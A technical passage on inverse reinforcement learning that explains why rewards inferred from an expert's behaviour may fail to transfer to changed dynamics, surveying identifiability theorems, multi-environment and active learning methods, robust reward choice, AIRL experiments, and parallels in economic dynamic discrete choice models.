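In an example with γ = 0.9, state s has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, while action b gives 0 and leads to state Y. The agent then stays in X or Y forever and receives no further reward. Shaping with the potential Φ(X) = −10 and Φ(Y) = Φ(s) = 0 changes the reward for action a to 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 and leaves the reward for b at 0. Staying in X now gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounted one step back to s, that total adds 9 to the −8, so the return for action a is still 1.

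If the two destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to Y and b to X, the true values don't change, because the true reward depends only on the action. The stored shaped reward gives different values:

| Action | True value before and after | Shaped value before the swap | Shaped value after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 | −8 + 0 = −8 |
| b | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

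After the swap, the reward still penalises action a, which no longer leads to X, and doesn't penalise b, which now does. A planner using this reward wrongly picks b. If the learner had stored the reward for each full transition, the penalty would have moved to b along with the destination, and the values would still be 1 and 0.

In general, when the dynamics change from P to P′, a shaped reward stored by state and action has the same effect as adding this error to the true reward:

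γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

In the example, the error is −9 for a and +9 for b. The observer's mistake in the two-corridor maze, where it credited rooms A and B instead of X and Y, has the same origin. Potentials of 10 for X and 1 for Y turn the true reward into the observer's reward, which is correct only while A leads to X.

### No guarantee under new dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same in the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, if the learner knows the dynamics, γ and how random the expert's choices are. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the training environment, so with unlimited data the learned reward ranks every policy there correctly.

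An optimal expert reveals less about the reward. The learner can choose any function of the states as the optimal values, then any rewards that match it and keep the same actions optimal. The learned reward therefore has the right optimal policies in the training environment but may rank other policies wrongly. Even getting the optimal policies right requires the expert to show every optimal action, including ties.

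The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Theorem 52 covers any behavioural model that can't detect S′-redistribution, which includes all three above. It shows that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones in even one state, some rewards that fit the behaviour equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment.

Even a small change in the environment can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure this error with a distance between rewards that ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much value an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. Theorem 53 shows that, whatever behaviour the learner observes, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new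 environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. At least one reward in such a pair is therefore about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

The icy route shows how a small change in the fall rate can matter so much. A reward of 60 for a safe crossing and −1,050 for a fall also averages 4.5 when the fall rate is 5 per cent. At 6 per cent, it averages −6.6, so a planner would switch to the dry route even though the icy route's true value is still 3.4. Larger payoffs that also average 4.5 at 5 per cent would make an even smaller change matter, and behaviour doesn't limit how large those payoffs could be.

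Theorem 54 is a similar result for the discount factor. It applies to any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or first visit another state for a reward of 2 and then continue to the destination for a reward of 0. The detour is better whatever the discount factor. Suppose we now add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the second. With γ = 0.9 the changes cancel, since 92 − 0.9 × 100 = 2. With γ = 0.95 the detour is worth 92 − 95 = −3, so the direct route looks better. A learner who watches an expert with one discount factor and plans with another can therefore choose the wrong route even if the environment stays the same.

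### What the theorems assume

A guarantee here means that every reward that fits the behaviour works in the new environment. Without one, the learned reward may still be right, because the true reward is among those that fit the walker's choices. Many others that fit would fail in colder weather, and Theorem 52 doesn't determine which fitting reward a particular algorithm will return.

Designing an algorithm to favour certain rewards, such as simple ones, doesn't restore the guarantee by itself. If two experts with different rewards behave identically, the algorithm infers the same reward for both. When their actual rewards require different policies in the new environment, the inferred reward must be wrong for at least one expert. In the icy route example, the simplest inferred reward incorrectly assigns the action a value of 4.5.

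Knowing that the true reward is ordinary doesn't help by itself either. The theorems hold for every true reward, because each has misleading alternatives that fit the same behaviour.

Restricting the true reward and the learner's answers to the same limited set can help. If rewards depend only on the state and action, no two of them differ by S′-redistribution alone, so Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. But this restriction excludes the walker's reward, which depends on whether the walker falls. It also still allows rewards to differ by potential shaping averaged over the old dynamics, as in the example with X and Y, where the true reward and the misleading one both depend only on the state and action.

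That ambiguity can also turn a small change into a large error. If Φ(X) is −100 instead of −10 and the destinations swap only 1 per cent of the time, the shaped reward values a at 0.1 and b at 0.9, so maximising it still leads to the wrong action. This shaped reward gives 10 per step in X and −89 for action a, although no true reward is larger than 1. A learner who knew the true range of rewards could therefore rule it out. Skalse and Abate similarly suggest that if true rewards are probably simple or sparse (zero almost everywhere), a learner restricted to such rewards may succeed with high probability. The theorems also concern a single training environment. Observing the expert in several can narrow the set of possible rewards, and under stronger assumptions even one environment can be enough for small changes.

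### Learning with the wrong dynamics

The results so far assume that the learner knows the dynamics in which the expert acted. In practice the learner may have to estimate them, or the expert may hold beliefs about them that the learner doesn't share. Theorem 62 shows that if the learner assumes any transition law other than the one the expert acted under, the learned reward may have the wrong optimal policies in any environment, including the one where the expert acted. This again applies to every behavioural model that can't detect S′-redistribution. Even if the two laws differ only slightly, the error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5 on Skalse and Abate's scale.

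A learner might know that the reward is 2 for the dry route and 10 for a safe crossing of the icy route, and infer from the expert's choices that the icy route is worth 2.5 more than the dry one. If it also knows that 5 per cent of crossings end in a fall, it can find the reward for a fall, y, by solving 9.5 + 0.05y = 4.5, and it correctly concludes that y is −100. If it instead believes that the fall rate is 10 per cent, it solves 9 + 0.1y = 4.5 and concludes that y is only −45. In a place where 10 per cent of crossings do end in a fall, it would choose the icy route expecting an average reward of 4.5, when the true average is −1. Knowing the rewards for the dry route and a safe crossing limits this error, which would have no limit if the learner had only the expert's choices.

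Mistakes about the expert's noise level matter much less. If the learner assumes the wrong noise parameter β in the Boltzmann model, all its inferred action values are too large or too small by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### The same problem in economics

Economists also infer what people want from what they do. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a firm or a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, weighing each option's immediate payoff against its effect on later choices. Random shocks to the payoffs explain why the same person sometimes chooses differently in the same situation. With the standard distribution of shocks, the choice probabilities are the same as in the maximum causal entropy model.

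Researchers estimate the payoffs and then predict behaviour under a new policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, call such a prediction identified if all payoffs consistent with the data lead to the same one. This can happen even when the data don't determine the payoffs.

They start from the same count of unknowns. Choose one action J as a reference, and let r_J list its payoff in every state. The data then determine the payoffs of every other action a once r_J is known:

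r_a = K_a r_J + b_a, where K_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and b_a can be calculated from the observed choices and transitions. The data do not determine r_J, and this ambiguity is potential shaping in another notation. Adding γP_JΦ − Φ to r_J in the formula adds γP_aΦ − Φ to r_a, which is the shaping term averaged over the next state.

When only the transition probabilities change, the predicted behaviour is identified only if K_a stays the same for every action. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and separately Norets and Tang, established this in 2014. The condition rarely holds, and it fails in the example with X and Y. With b as the reference action, the row of K_a for state s has −9 for X and 9 for Y before the swap, and 9 for X and −9 for Y after it.

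Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that many predictions fail when only the payoffs change. They simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 per period while active, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on all three, so they often assume that the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. If they assume no scrap value, the estimated cost of entry is −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. If they assume no fixed cost, the estimate is 113.5. The true payoffs and both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour equally well. The table gives the probability that the firm enters when demand is low.

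| Change | True model | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry cost falls by 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost falls by 10 per cent | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Demand fluctuates differently | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

A subsidy of 0.9 and a 10 per cent discount are the same policy when entry costs 9. But a researcher who calculates the discount from the estimated entry cost gets the wrong answer, and under the first assumption even the direction is wrong. The fixed subsidy avoids this problem because it adds a known amount to the payoffs, whatever they are.

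The last row is an exception, a change in dynamics that is identified. The firm doesn't influence demand, and the researcher knows how demand affects the firm's operating profits. The unknown costs depend only on whether the firm was already active, and the change doesn't alter that part of the dynamics. This exception depends on splitting the payoffs correctly into known profits and unknown costs.

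The problem also arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used annual satellite-based records of land use to study how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that leaving land without crops has no cost or benefit of its own. They tested this assumption using farmland resale prices as a measure of each state's long-run value, which is the number per state that choices don't determine. Based on these prices, they rejected the assumption. They estimated that taking land out of crops costs about $2,400 an acre on average, though with a wide margin of error.

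The two models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, because the data identify how owners respond to returns. For a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertilizer, their predictions differed, even in the direction of the change. Without the resale prices, the observed choices could not have shown which prediction was wrong.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues take the discount factor as known. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) examines how to identify it together with the payoffs, and includes an application to agricultural land use. The data determine few predictions exactly, so *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, studies how far the data can narrow the range of possible outcomes.

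### Reward weights fitted in one environment

An agent with successor features values an action at ψ · w, so what these results imply for it depends on how it obtained w. If it fitted w to rewards it observed directly, potential shaping is not a problem, but averaging can be. If its only feature for the icy route is that it took the route, regression gives that feature a weight of 4.5, which is wrong once the fall rate changes. With separate features for crossing safely and for falling, the weights are 10 and −100, which stay correct at any fall rate. However, the agent must experience a fall to learn the second weight, and at a fall rate of 5 per cent it has a 36 per cent chance of making 20 crossings without one. If that weight is still at its initial value of zero when the fall rate rises to 30 per cent, the agent will value the route at 7 instead of −23.

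If the agent instead infers w from an expert's choices, both ambiguities apply. Suppose the expert is Boltzmann-rational, and let ψ be the successor features of the optimal policy. Adding a vector d to the weights leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged exactly when, in each state, ψ(s, a) · d is the same for every action. New dynamics change ψ, so ψ(s, a) · d may then differ between actions.

In the example with X and Y, let the four features be taking action a, taking action b, being in X and being in Y. Before the swap, ψ is (1, 0, 9, 0) for a and (0, 1, 0, 9) for b. The true weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the shaped weights are (−8, 0, 1, 0), so d is (−9, 0, 1, 0). Its product with ψ is zero for both actions. After the swap, ψ is (1, 0, 0, 9) for a and (0, 1, 9, 0) for b. The products become −9 for a and 9 for b, so an agent using the shaped weights picks b, the wrong action, even if it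 has relearned the successor features perfectly.

Such weights can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. If a new task adds 1 to the reward for action a, the shaped weights correctly value it at −7 + 9 = 2. If the task instead doubles the reward, the true value is again 2, but the shaped weights give −16 + 9 = −7, so the agent avoids the action even though it has become more valuable. An agent that learns its weights from an expert's behaviour can therefore safely add known amounts to the reward but can't safely rescale individual weights.

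Using fewer features can remove the ambiguity. With features only for the two actions, the learner cannot express the shaped reward, because that reward includes a bonus for being in X. It then infers from the expert's choices that the reward for a is 1 higher than for b. If the expert really cares about the actions, this stays correct after the swap. But an expert who cares only about being in X, and values each step there at 1/9, would make the same choices before the swap, since 9 × 1/9 = 1. The learner would infer the same reward, and after the swap it would choose a while the expert chose b.

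## Learning a reward from several environments

Watching the walker at one fall rate gave the learner one equation with two unknowns, the reward for a safe crossing and the reward for a fall. A second fall rate adds a second equation. Suppose the learner knows that the dry route has a reward of 2, and works out from the walker's choices that the icy route's average reward is 4.5 when 5 per cent of crossings end in a fall and 3.4 when 6 per cent do. Only a reward of 10 for a safe crossing and −100 for a fall gives both averages.

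But these two equations are almost the same, so a small error changes the inferred reward a lot. If the learner estimates 3.5 instead of 3.4 at the higher fall rate, it concludes that the reward for a fall is −90.5. If the second fall rate is 30 per cent, the same error of 0.1 leads to −99.6. A second environment therefore helps only to the extent that it differs from the first in ways that affect the expert's choices.

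### What two environments leave hidden

Most of the results below concern rewards that depend only on the state and action, and experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for random choices, called causal entropy. In a single environment, such an expert's behaviour reveals the reward only up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) also prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The hidden changes, meaning changes to the reward that leave the expert's behaviour the same, are the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), averaged over the next state, for every potential Φ. They form a subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another.

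Each transition law has its own subspace of hidden reward changes. If the learner watches experts with the same reward in two environments, a change stays hidden only if it lies in both subspaces. Equivalently, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the reward can't be determined if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward. Adding the same constant to every reward always stays hidden, but this is harmless because it doesn't affect how policies rank in any environment.

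In the example with states s, X and Y, the expert prefers action a both before and after the destinations are swapped. The shaped reward favours b after the swap, so watching the expert in both environments rules out that reward. But the learner can still add one number to the reward for both actions in s, and a different number to every reward in X and Y, without contradicting the expert's behaviour, because the agent never returns to s in either environment. These additions don't matter in a third environment that only changes the chances of reaching X or Y from s. If the third environment has a way back from X to s, the learner may wrongly take it or wrongly avoid it.

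### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, but their condition is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ for the two environments side by side, then stack the results for all actions. With |S| states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

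rank = 2|S| − 1

Each of the 2|S| columns is the reward change that comes from shaping a single state in one of the environments. The rank is the number of independent columns, and it falls short of 2|S| by one for each independent reward change that neither environment reveals. It always falls short by at least one because of the constant. In the example with X and Y, there are six columns, and the rank is 4 instead of 5 because of the extra freedom in s.

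Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 10-by-10 grid, with 20 and 40 per cent random movement, also met the rank condition. The two experts can act in the same environment if they have different discount factors and the environment meets a similar condition.

However, many realistic environments contain something that the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the price of a product. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the full reward in these environments. For example, an expert might get a bonus whenever the wind blows from the north. Since nothing it does affects the wind, its behaviour never reveals the bonus.

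That bonus also doesn't matter as long as the agent can't control the wind, so transfer doesn't require determining the full reward. A reward that fits two experts is guaranteed to give the right optimal policy in a third environment exactly when observing a third expert there would add no information about the reward. This can again be checked by comparing ranks, using only the dynamics and discount factors. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts with different wind distributions were enough for transfer to any other wind distribution, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

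The same happened in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, far below the required 799, but the learner could still predict the firm's decisions when productivity was much more volatile than in either observed environment. When the reward was also assumed to be a weighted sum of three quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the learner could determine it exactly.

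### A reward with the wrong sign

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's exact choice probabilities. With limited demonstrations, passing the rank condition may guarantee very little. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with states 0 and 1 and actions 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with 75 per cent probability, whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 25 per cent, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

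Suppose the learner settles on a reward of −1 in state 1, which has the wrong sign. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert would take both equally often under either the true reward or the wrong one. In the second environment, only the choice in state 0 matters. If β is one percentage point, the expert takes the better action there 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent under the wrong reward. The learner would have to see nearly 200,000 choices in state 0 to tell with 97.5 per cent confidence whether the expert takes the better action more or less than half the time. Yet the two environments pass the rank condition for any β above zero.

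In a third environment, the agent's actions matter much more. Action 0 keeps it in state 0, while action 1 takes it to state 1, where it then stays forever. In state 0, an expert with the true reward moves to state 1 with a probability of 79 per cent per step, while an agent with the wrong reward stays put with a probability of 96 per cent. On average over the two starting states, the agent loses about 4.81 of the 16.2 that the expert would get, counting the bonus for random choices. (The formula printed in the paper for this environment has state 1 where state 0 should be. The version described here gives the paper's figure of 4.81.)

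### Angles between environments

When β is small, the subspaces of hidden changes for the first two environments in this example are almost parallel, even though the agent mostly ends up in state 0 in one environment and in state 1 in the other. This is because shifting the next-state probabilities by the same amount for every state and action only adds a constant to each shaping term. If β were zero, the two subspaces would be identical.

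Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen, until none are left. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant changes. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, so its size measures by how much the environments satisfy the condition.

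Their Theorem 3.10 applies when each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The learned reward then transfers to every possible transition law, with

loss ≤ ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the environment, the range of possible rewards and how random the expert is. The proof has three steps. If an expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward must be close to the true one, apart from shaping in that expert's environment. Two environments therefore confine the learned reward to the overlap of two strips around the true reward. The closer the strips are to parallel, the longer the overlap, and its length is proportional to 1/sin(θ₂/2). Finally, if two rewards are close up to a constant, an agent that optimises one does nearly as well on the other in any environment.

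The loss grows with the square of that length. The angle alone contributes a factor of 2 when θ₂ is 90 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at 1 degree.

The constants are much worse. Even at 90 degrees, the theorem multiplies ε̂ by about 10¹⁸ in an example with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, a uniformly random starting state, rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and a weight of 1 on the bonus for random choices. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, the experts would have to be optimal under the learned reward to within about 10⁻¹⁹. Much of this factor comes from a term that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). Using Tsallis entropy as the randomness bonus makes the growth polynomial, but the factor is still about 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these worst-case guarantees may be improvable.

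They also tested whether the angle predicts transfer in practice. On a 6-by-6 grid, one expert acted with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The wind pushed the agent one extra square with a probability between 1 and 100 per cent, and stronger wind made θ₂ larger. For each of ten random rewards, the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. They then tested the learned rewards in a strong south wind and on a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a new direction (for example, "right" moved it down).

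Transfer improved as the angle increased in both tests, and it improved more on the grid with the changed actions. The learner needed a very large number of demonstrations even on this small grid. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the learner tries to match the exact frequencies in the expert's data. They suggest restricting the reward to fewer features.

### Transfer from a single environment

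A large angle between two training environments helps the learner determine the reward. With only one training environment, what matters is that the new environment is similar to it, so the angles between them should be small. Theorem 3.11 gives

loss ≤ (2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max)

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the training environment and the new one, and D is the largest possible distance between two rewards in the allowed range. In the two-state setting used above, with a perfect fit (ε̂ = 0), an average loss of at most 0.1 per step requires θ_max to be below about 0.14 degrees. For a perfect fit, the paper's other results also give a simpler bound of 2D sin θ_max, which allows about 1.4 degrees.

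Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some rewards that fit the expert's behaviour have the wrong optimal policies, and that the error can be close to the maximum. Theorem 3.11 is consistent with this result because it makes stronger assumptions and guarantees less.

It allows only rewards that depend on the state and action, which removes the ambiguity caused by averaging over outcomes. To apply it to the walker, the learner would have to treat having fallen as a separate state with its own reward.

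It also limits the size of the rewards. This rules out the penalty of −89 that misled the learner in the X and Y example when the destinations swapped 1 per cent of the time. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, then after such a swap no shaped reward that fits the expert can change the difference in value between a and b by more than 0.06. The true difference is 1, so the learner still chooses correctly.

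The expert must also make some random choices for its behaviour to determine the reward up to shaping. If the expert is perfectly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits its behaviour as well as the true reward does but gives no guidance in a new environment.

Finally, Theorem 3.11 allows a small loss. Skalse and Abate's measure of error depends on how two rewards rank policies, so it can be large even if the policies differ very little in value. If no loss is acceptable, the two results agree. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown earlier that, unless the set of possible rewards has fewer dimensions, a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to all nearby environments.

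### Choosing where to watch the expert

So far, the learner has had to use whatever environments the experts happened to act in. In a robotics laboratory, it may be easy to change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set.

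The identifiable subspace of an environment consists of all the directions in which changing the reward would affect the expert's behaviour there. The more a change affects behaviour, the fewer demonstrations the learner needs to detect it. The learner can't detect changes in directions outside the subspace, however many demonstrations it sees.

The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through all the available environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is roughly right.
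2. It then repeatedly chooses the environment whose optimal policy depends most on the parts of the reward that it still knows least about. After each demonstration, it updates its estimate and chooses again.

Uncertainty about part of the reward matters only if behaviour in some environment depends on that part. A learner that chooses its data on this basis collects it where a mistake could still have the worst consequences.

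With n rounds and m demonstrations per round, the loss in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/(nm), as long as m is not too large and the warm-up takes at most half the rounds. The loss also depends on the number of identifiable reward dimensions but, after the warm-up, not on the number of environments. If the learner kept cycling through the environments, the guaranteed bound on the loss would grow with the number of environments.

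A new environment outside the set adds a loss that no amount of data from the set can remove. The loss depends on how much the best behaviour in the new environment relies on directions that none of the available environments reveal. The identifiable subspaces depend only on the dynamics and the features, so a learner that knows the new dynamics can check for this reliance before it acts. This partly meets the second requirement of safe transfer, that someone can detect a failure before it does harm.

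Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave the learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

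| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (an earlier active method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments helped most in the evenly different sets, where even cycling through the environments in turn cut the loss to about a sixth of that from a single environment. Actively choosing environments helped mainly in the unevenly different sets. With only one training environment, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. The common argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a reward transfers better than a copied policy, held in these tests only when the reward was learned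 from several environments.

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. With active choice, the learner often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

In both experiments, active choice worked better without the warm-up, although the guarantee requires one. The learner can't compute the right length for the warm-up because it depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers set it to a third of the demonstrations. In the random environments, there were only ten environments and a single one reveals about 80 dimensions of the reward. This makes the guarantee for active choice weaker than the one for taking turns, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement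 there.

The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert deviates from the assumed model, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to the deviation. All the experiments used small environments where the learner could calculate optimal policies exactly.

### Acting on a partly known reward

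Often no second environment is available, and several rewards still fit the data. Many algorithms then pick one and plan as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit.

Suppose the learner has seen the walker only at a 5 per cent fall rate, and must choose a route at 30 per cent. It knows that the dry route gives a reward of 2 and that all rewards lie between −100 and 10. At one extreme, the rewards that fit what it has seen are 10 for a safe crossing and −100 for a fall. At the other, they are about 4.2 for a safe crossing and 10 for a fall. The icy route is therefore worth between −23 and 5.9 at the new fall rate. It could be up to 25 worse than the dry route but at most 3.9 better, so the learner takes the dry route.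 If it had picked the simplest reward that fits, 4.5 for either outcome, it would have taken the icy route.

The learner can compute the figure of 3.9 before acting, and an operator who finds it too high can collect more data first. Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate this by estimating how strongly a simulated person prefers one policy over another. The person's demonstrations and comparisons were compatible with any difference in value between −0.62 and 1.02. Their algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward that fit the data could have been off by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. In its main form, the algorithm compares two given policies and doesn't search for the best policy under new dynamics.

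For that problem, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest minimising the average loss instead, because the worst-case policy is generally hard to compute and can be too cautious. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. The learner can therefore average all the rewards that fit, within some limits, and plan once with that average, which they call the centroid. In the walker example, the icy route is worth about −8.5 under the centroid at the new fall rate, so the learner again takes the dry route.

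Both approaches depend on the limits placed on the rewards. If rewards can lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, either route could lose more than 260, though the icy route's worst case is slightly smaller. Without limits, the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the learner does. Averaging also requires choosing how to weight the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, weighting all rewards within a fixed range equally, makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They construct limits that avoid this.

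The computed worst case is also wrong if the true reward lies outside the limits. The strange reward of 0 for a safe crossing and 90 for a fall also fits the walker's choices, and under it, taking the dry route would lose 25, more than the computed worst case of 3.9.

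## Retraining agents on learned rewards in changed environments

Experiments can test how well learned rewards transfer in practice more directly than worst-case theorems, which don't settle the question. Researchers learn a reward in one environment, train a new agent on it in another, and score that agent with the true reward, which they know and the agent doesn't. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced two environments for this test, which later researchers have reused, and a method designed to pass it.

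### A reward and a shaping term

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action, and f is a learned score. The agent's reward is f − log π(a | s), which is the score plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Once the agent matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's own choice probability.

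If f can be any function of the state and action, it is of little use in a new environment. An expert who takes the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time produces scores of −0.31 and −1.31, whatever the reason for the preference. An agent trained on these scores elsewhere just learns to repeat the expert's old choices. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

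The first part, g, depends only on the state. The rest is a potential-shaping term built from h, so h can absorb changes to the reward that can't be inferred from behaviour in the training environment. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant.

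This result also requires the dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect all states. Shaping usually changes the rewards for different actions by different amounts, which a state-only reward can't express. A state-only reward can express shaping only if all the states the agent can reach in one step from any given state have the same potential. If the dynamics are decomposable, the potential must then be the same everywhere.

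The two-corridor maze violates this condition because no room leads to both X and Y. The observer's mistaken reward for rooms A and B depends only on the state and still fits the expert's choices. If the expert could also wait in A and B, these four rooms would be linked and the observer could detect the mistake, because an expert who valued A itself would stay there, while the real expert would move on to X.

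With random transitions, linked states are not enough to determine a state-only reward. In the first of the two-state environments from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, both states are linked, but actions have no effect, so the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives another counterexample and proposes a different condition, that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P here is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy. But the two-state environment also satisfies this condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee a correct reward either. Behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant only if, for every non-constant potential, some state has at least two actions that give different expected values of the potential at the next state.

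### The changed maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a planner using that reward under new dynamics performed optimally. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the planner did only slightly better than acting at random.

The next test was a small maze in which the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the new agent to the goal. The state-action version rewarded the old route, which was now blocked. Directly reusing a policy that imitated the expert gave a return of −29.9. An earlier adversarial method, which judges whole trajectories instead of single steps, gave −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

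In the last test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. The new agent had the same body, but its two front legs were shrunk and disabled, so it had to turn around and crawl with its hind legs to make progress. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which repeats the test, reports that the disabled joints were about 150 times as hard to move as normal.

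| What the new agent used | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from the earlier method | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the earlier method | −44.8 |
| Policy imitating the expert | −58.8 |

The state-action version of AIRL also failed to move the ant forwards. The imitating policy had been nearly optimal on the undamaged ant, so good performance in training didn't predict transfer. A state-only reward wasn't sufficient either, since the earlier method used one and still failed. However, that method had performed poorly even on the ordinary ant, with a return of 460.6 against the expert's 1,537.9.

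In experiments by Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copied actions did. Their rewards could depend on the action, which may explain the difference.

### What a state-only reward cannot express

A state-only reward can include the walker's penalty for falling if having fallen is a separate state, but it can't include the effort of walking, the fuel a manoeuvre uses, or a firm's cost of entering a market. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's assumptions, because people's and firms' payoffs usually depend on their actions.

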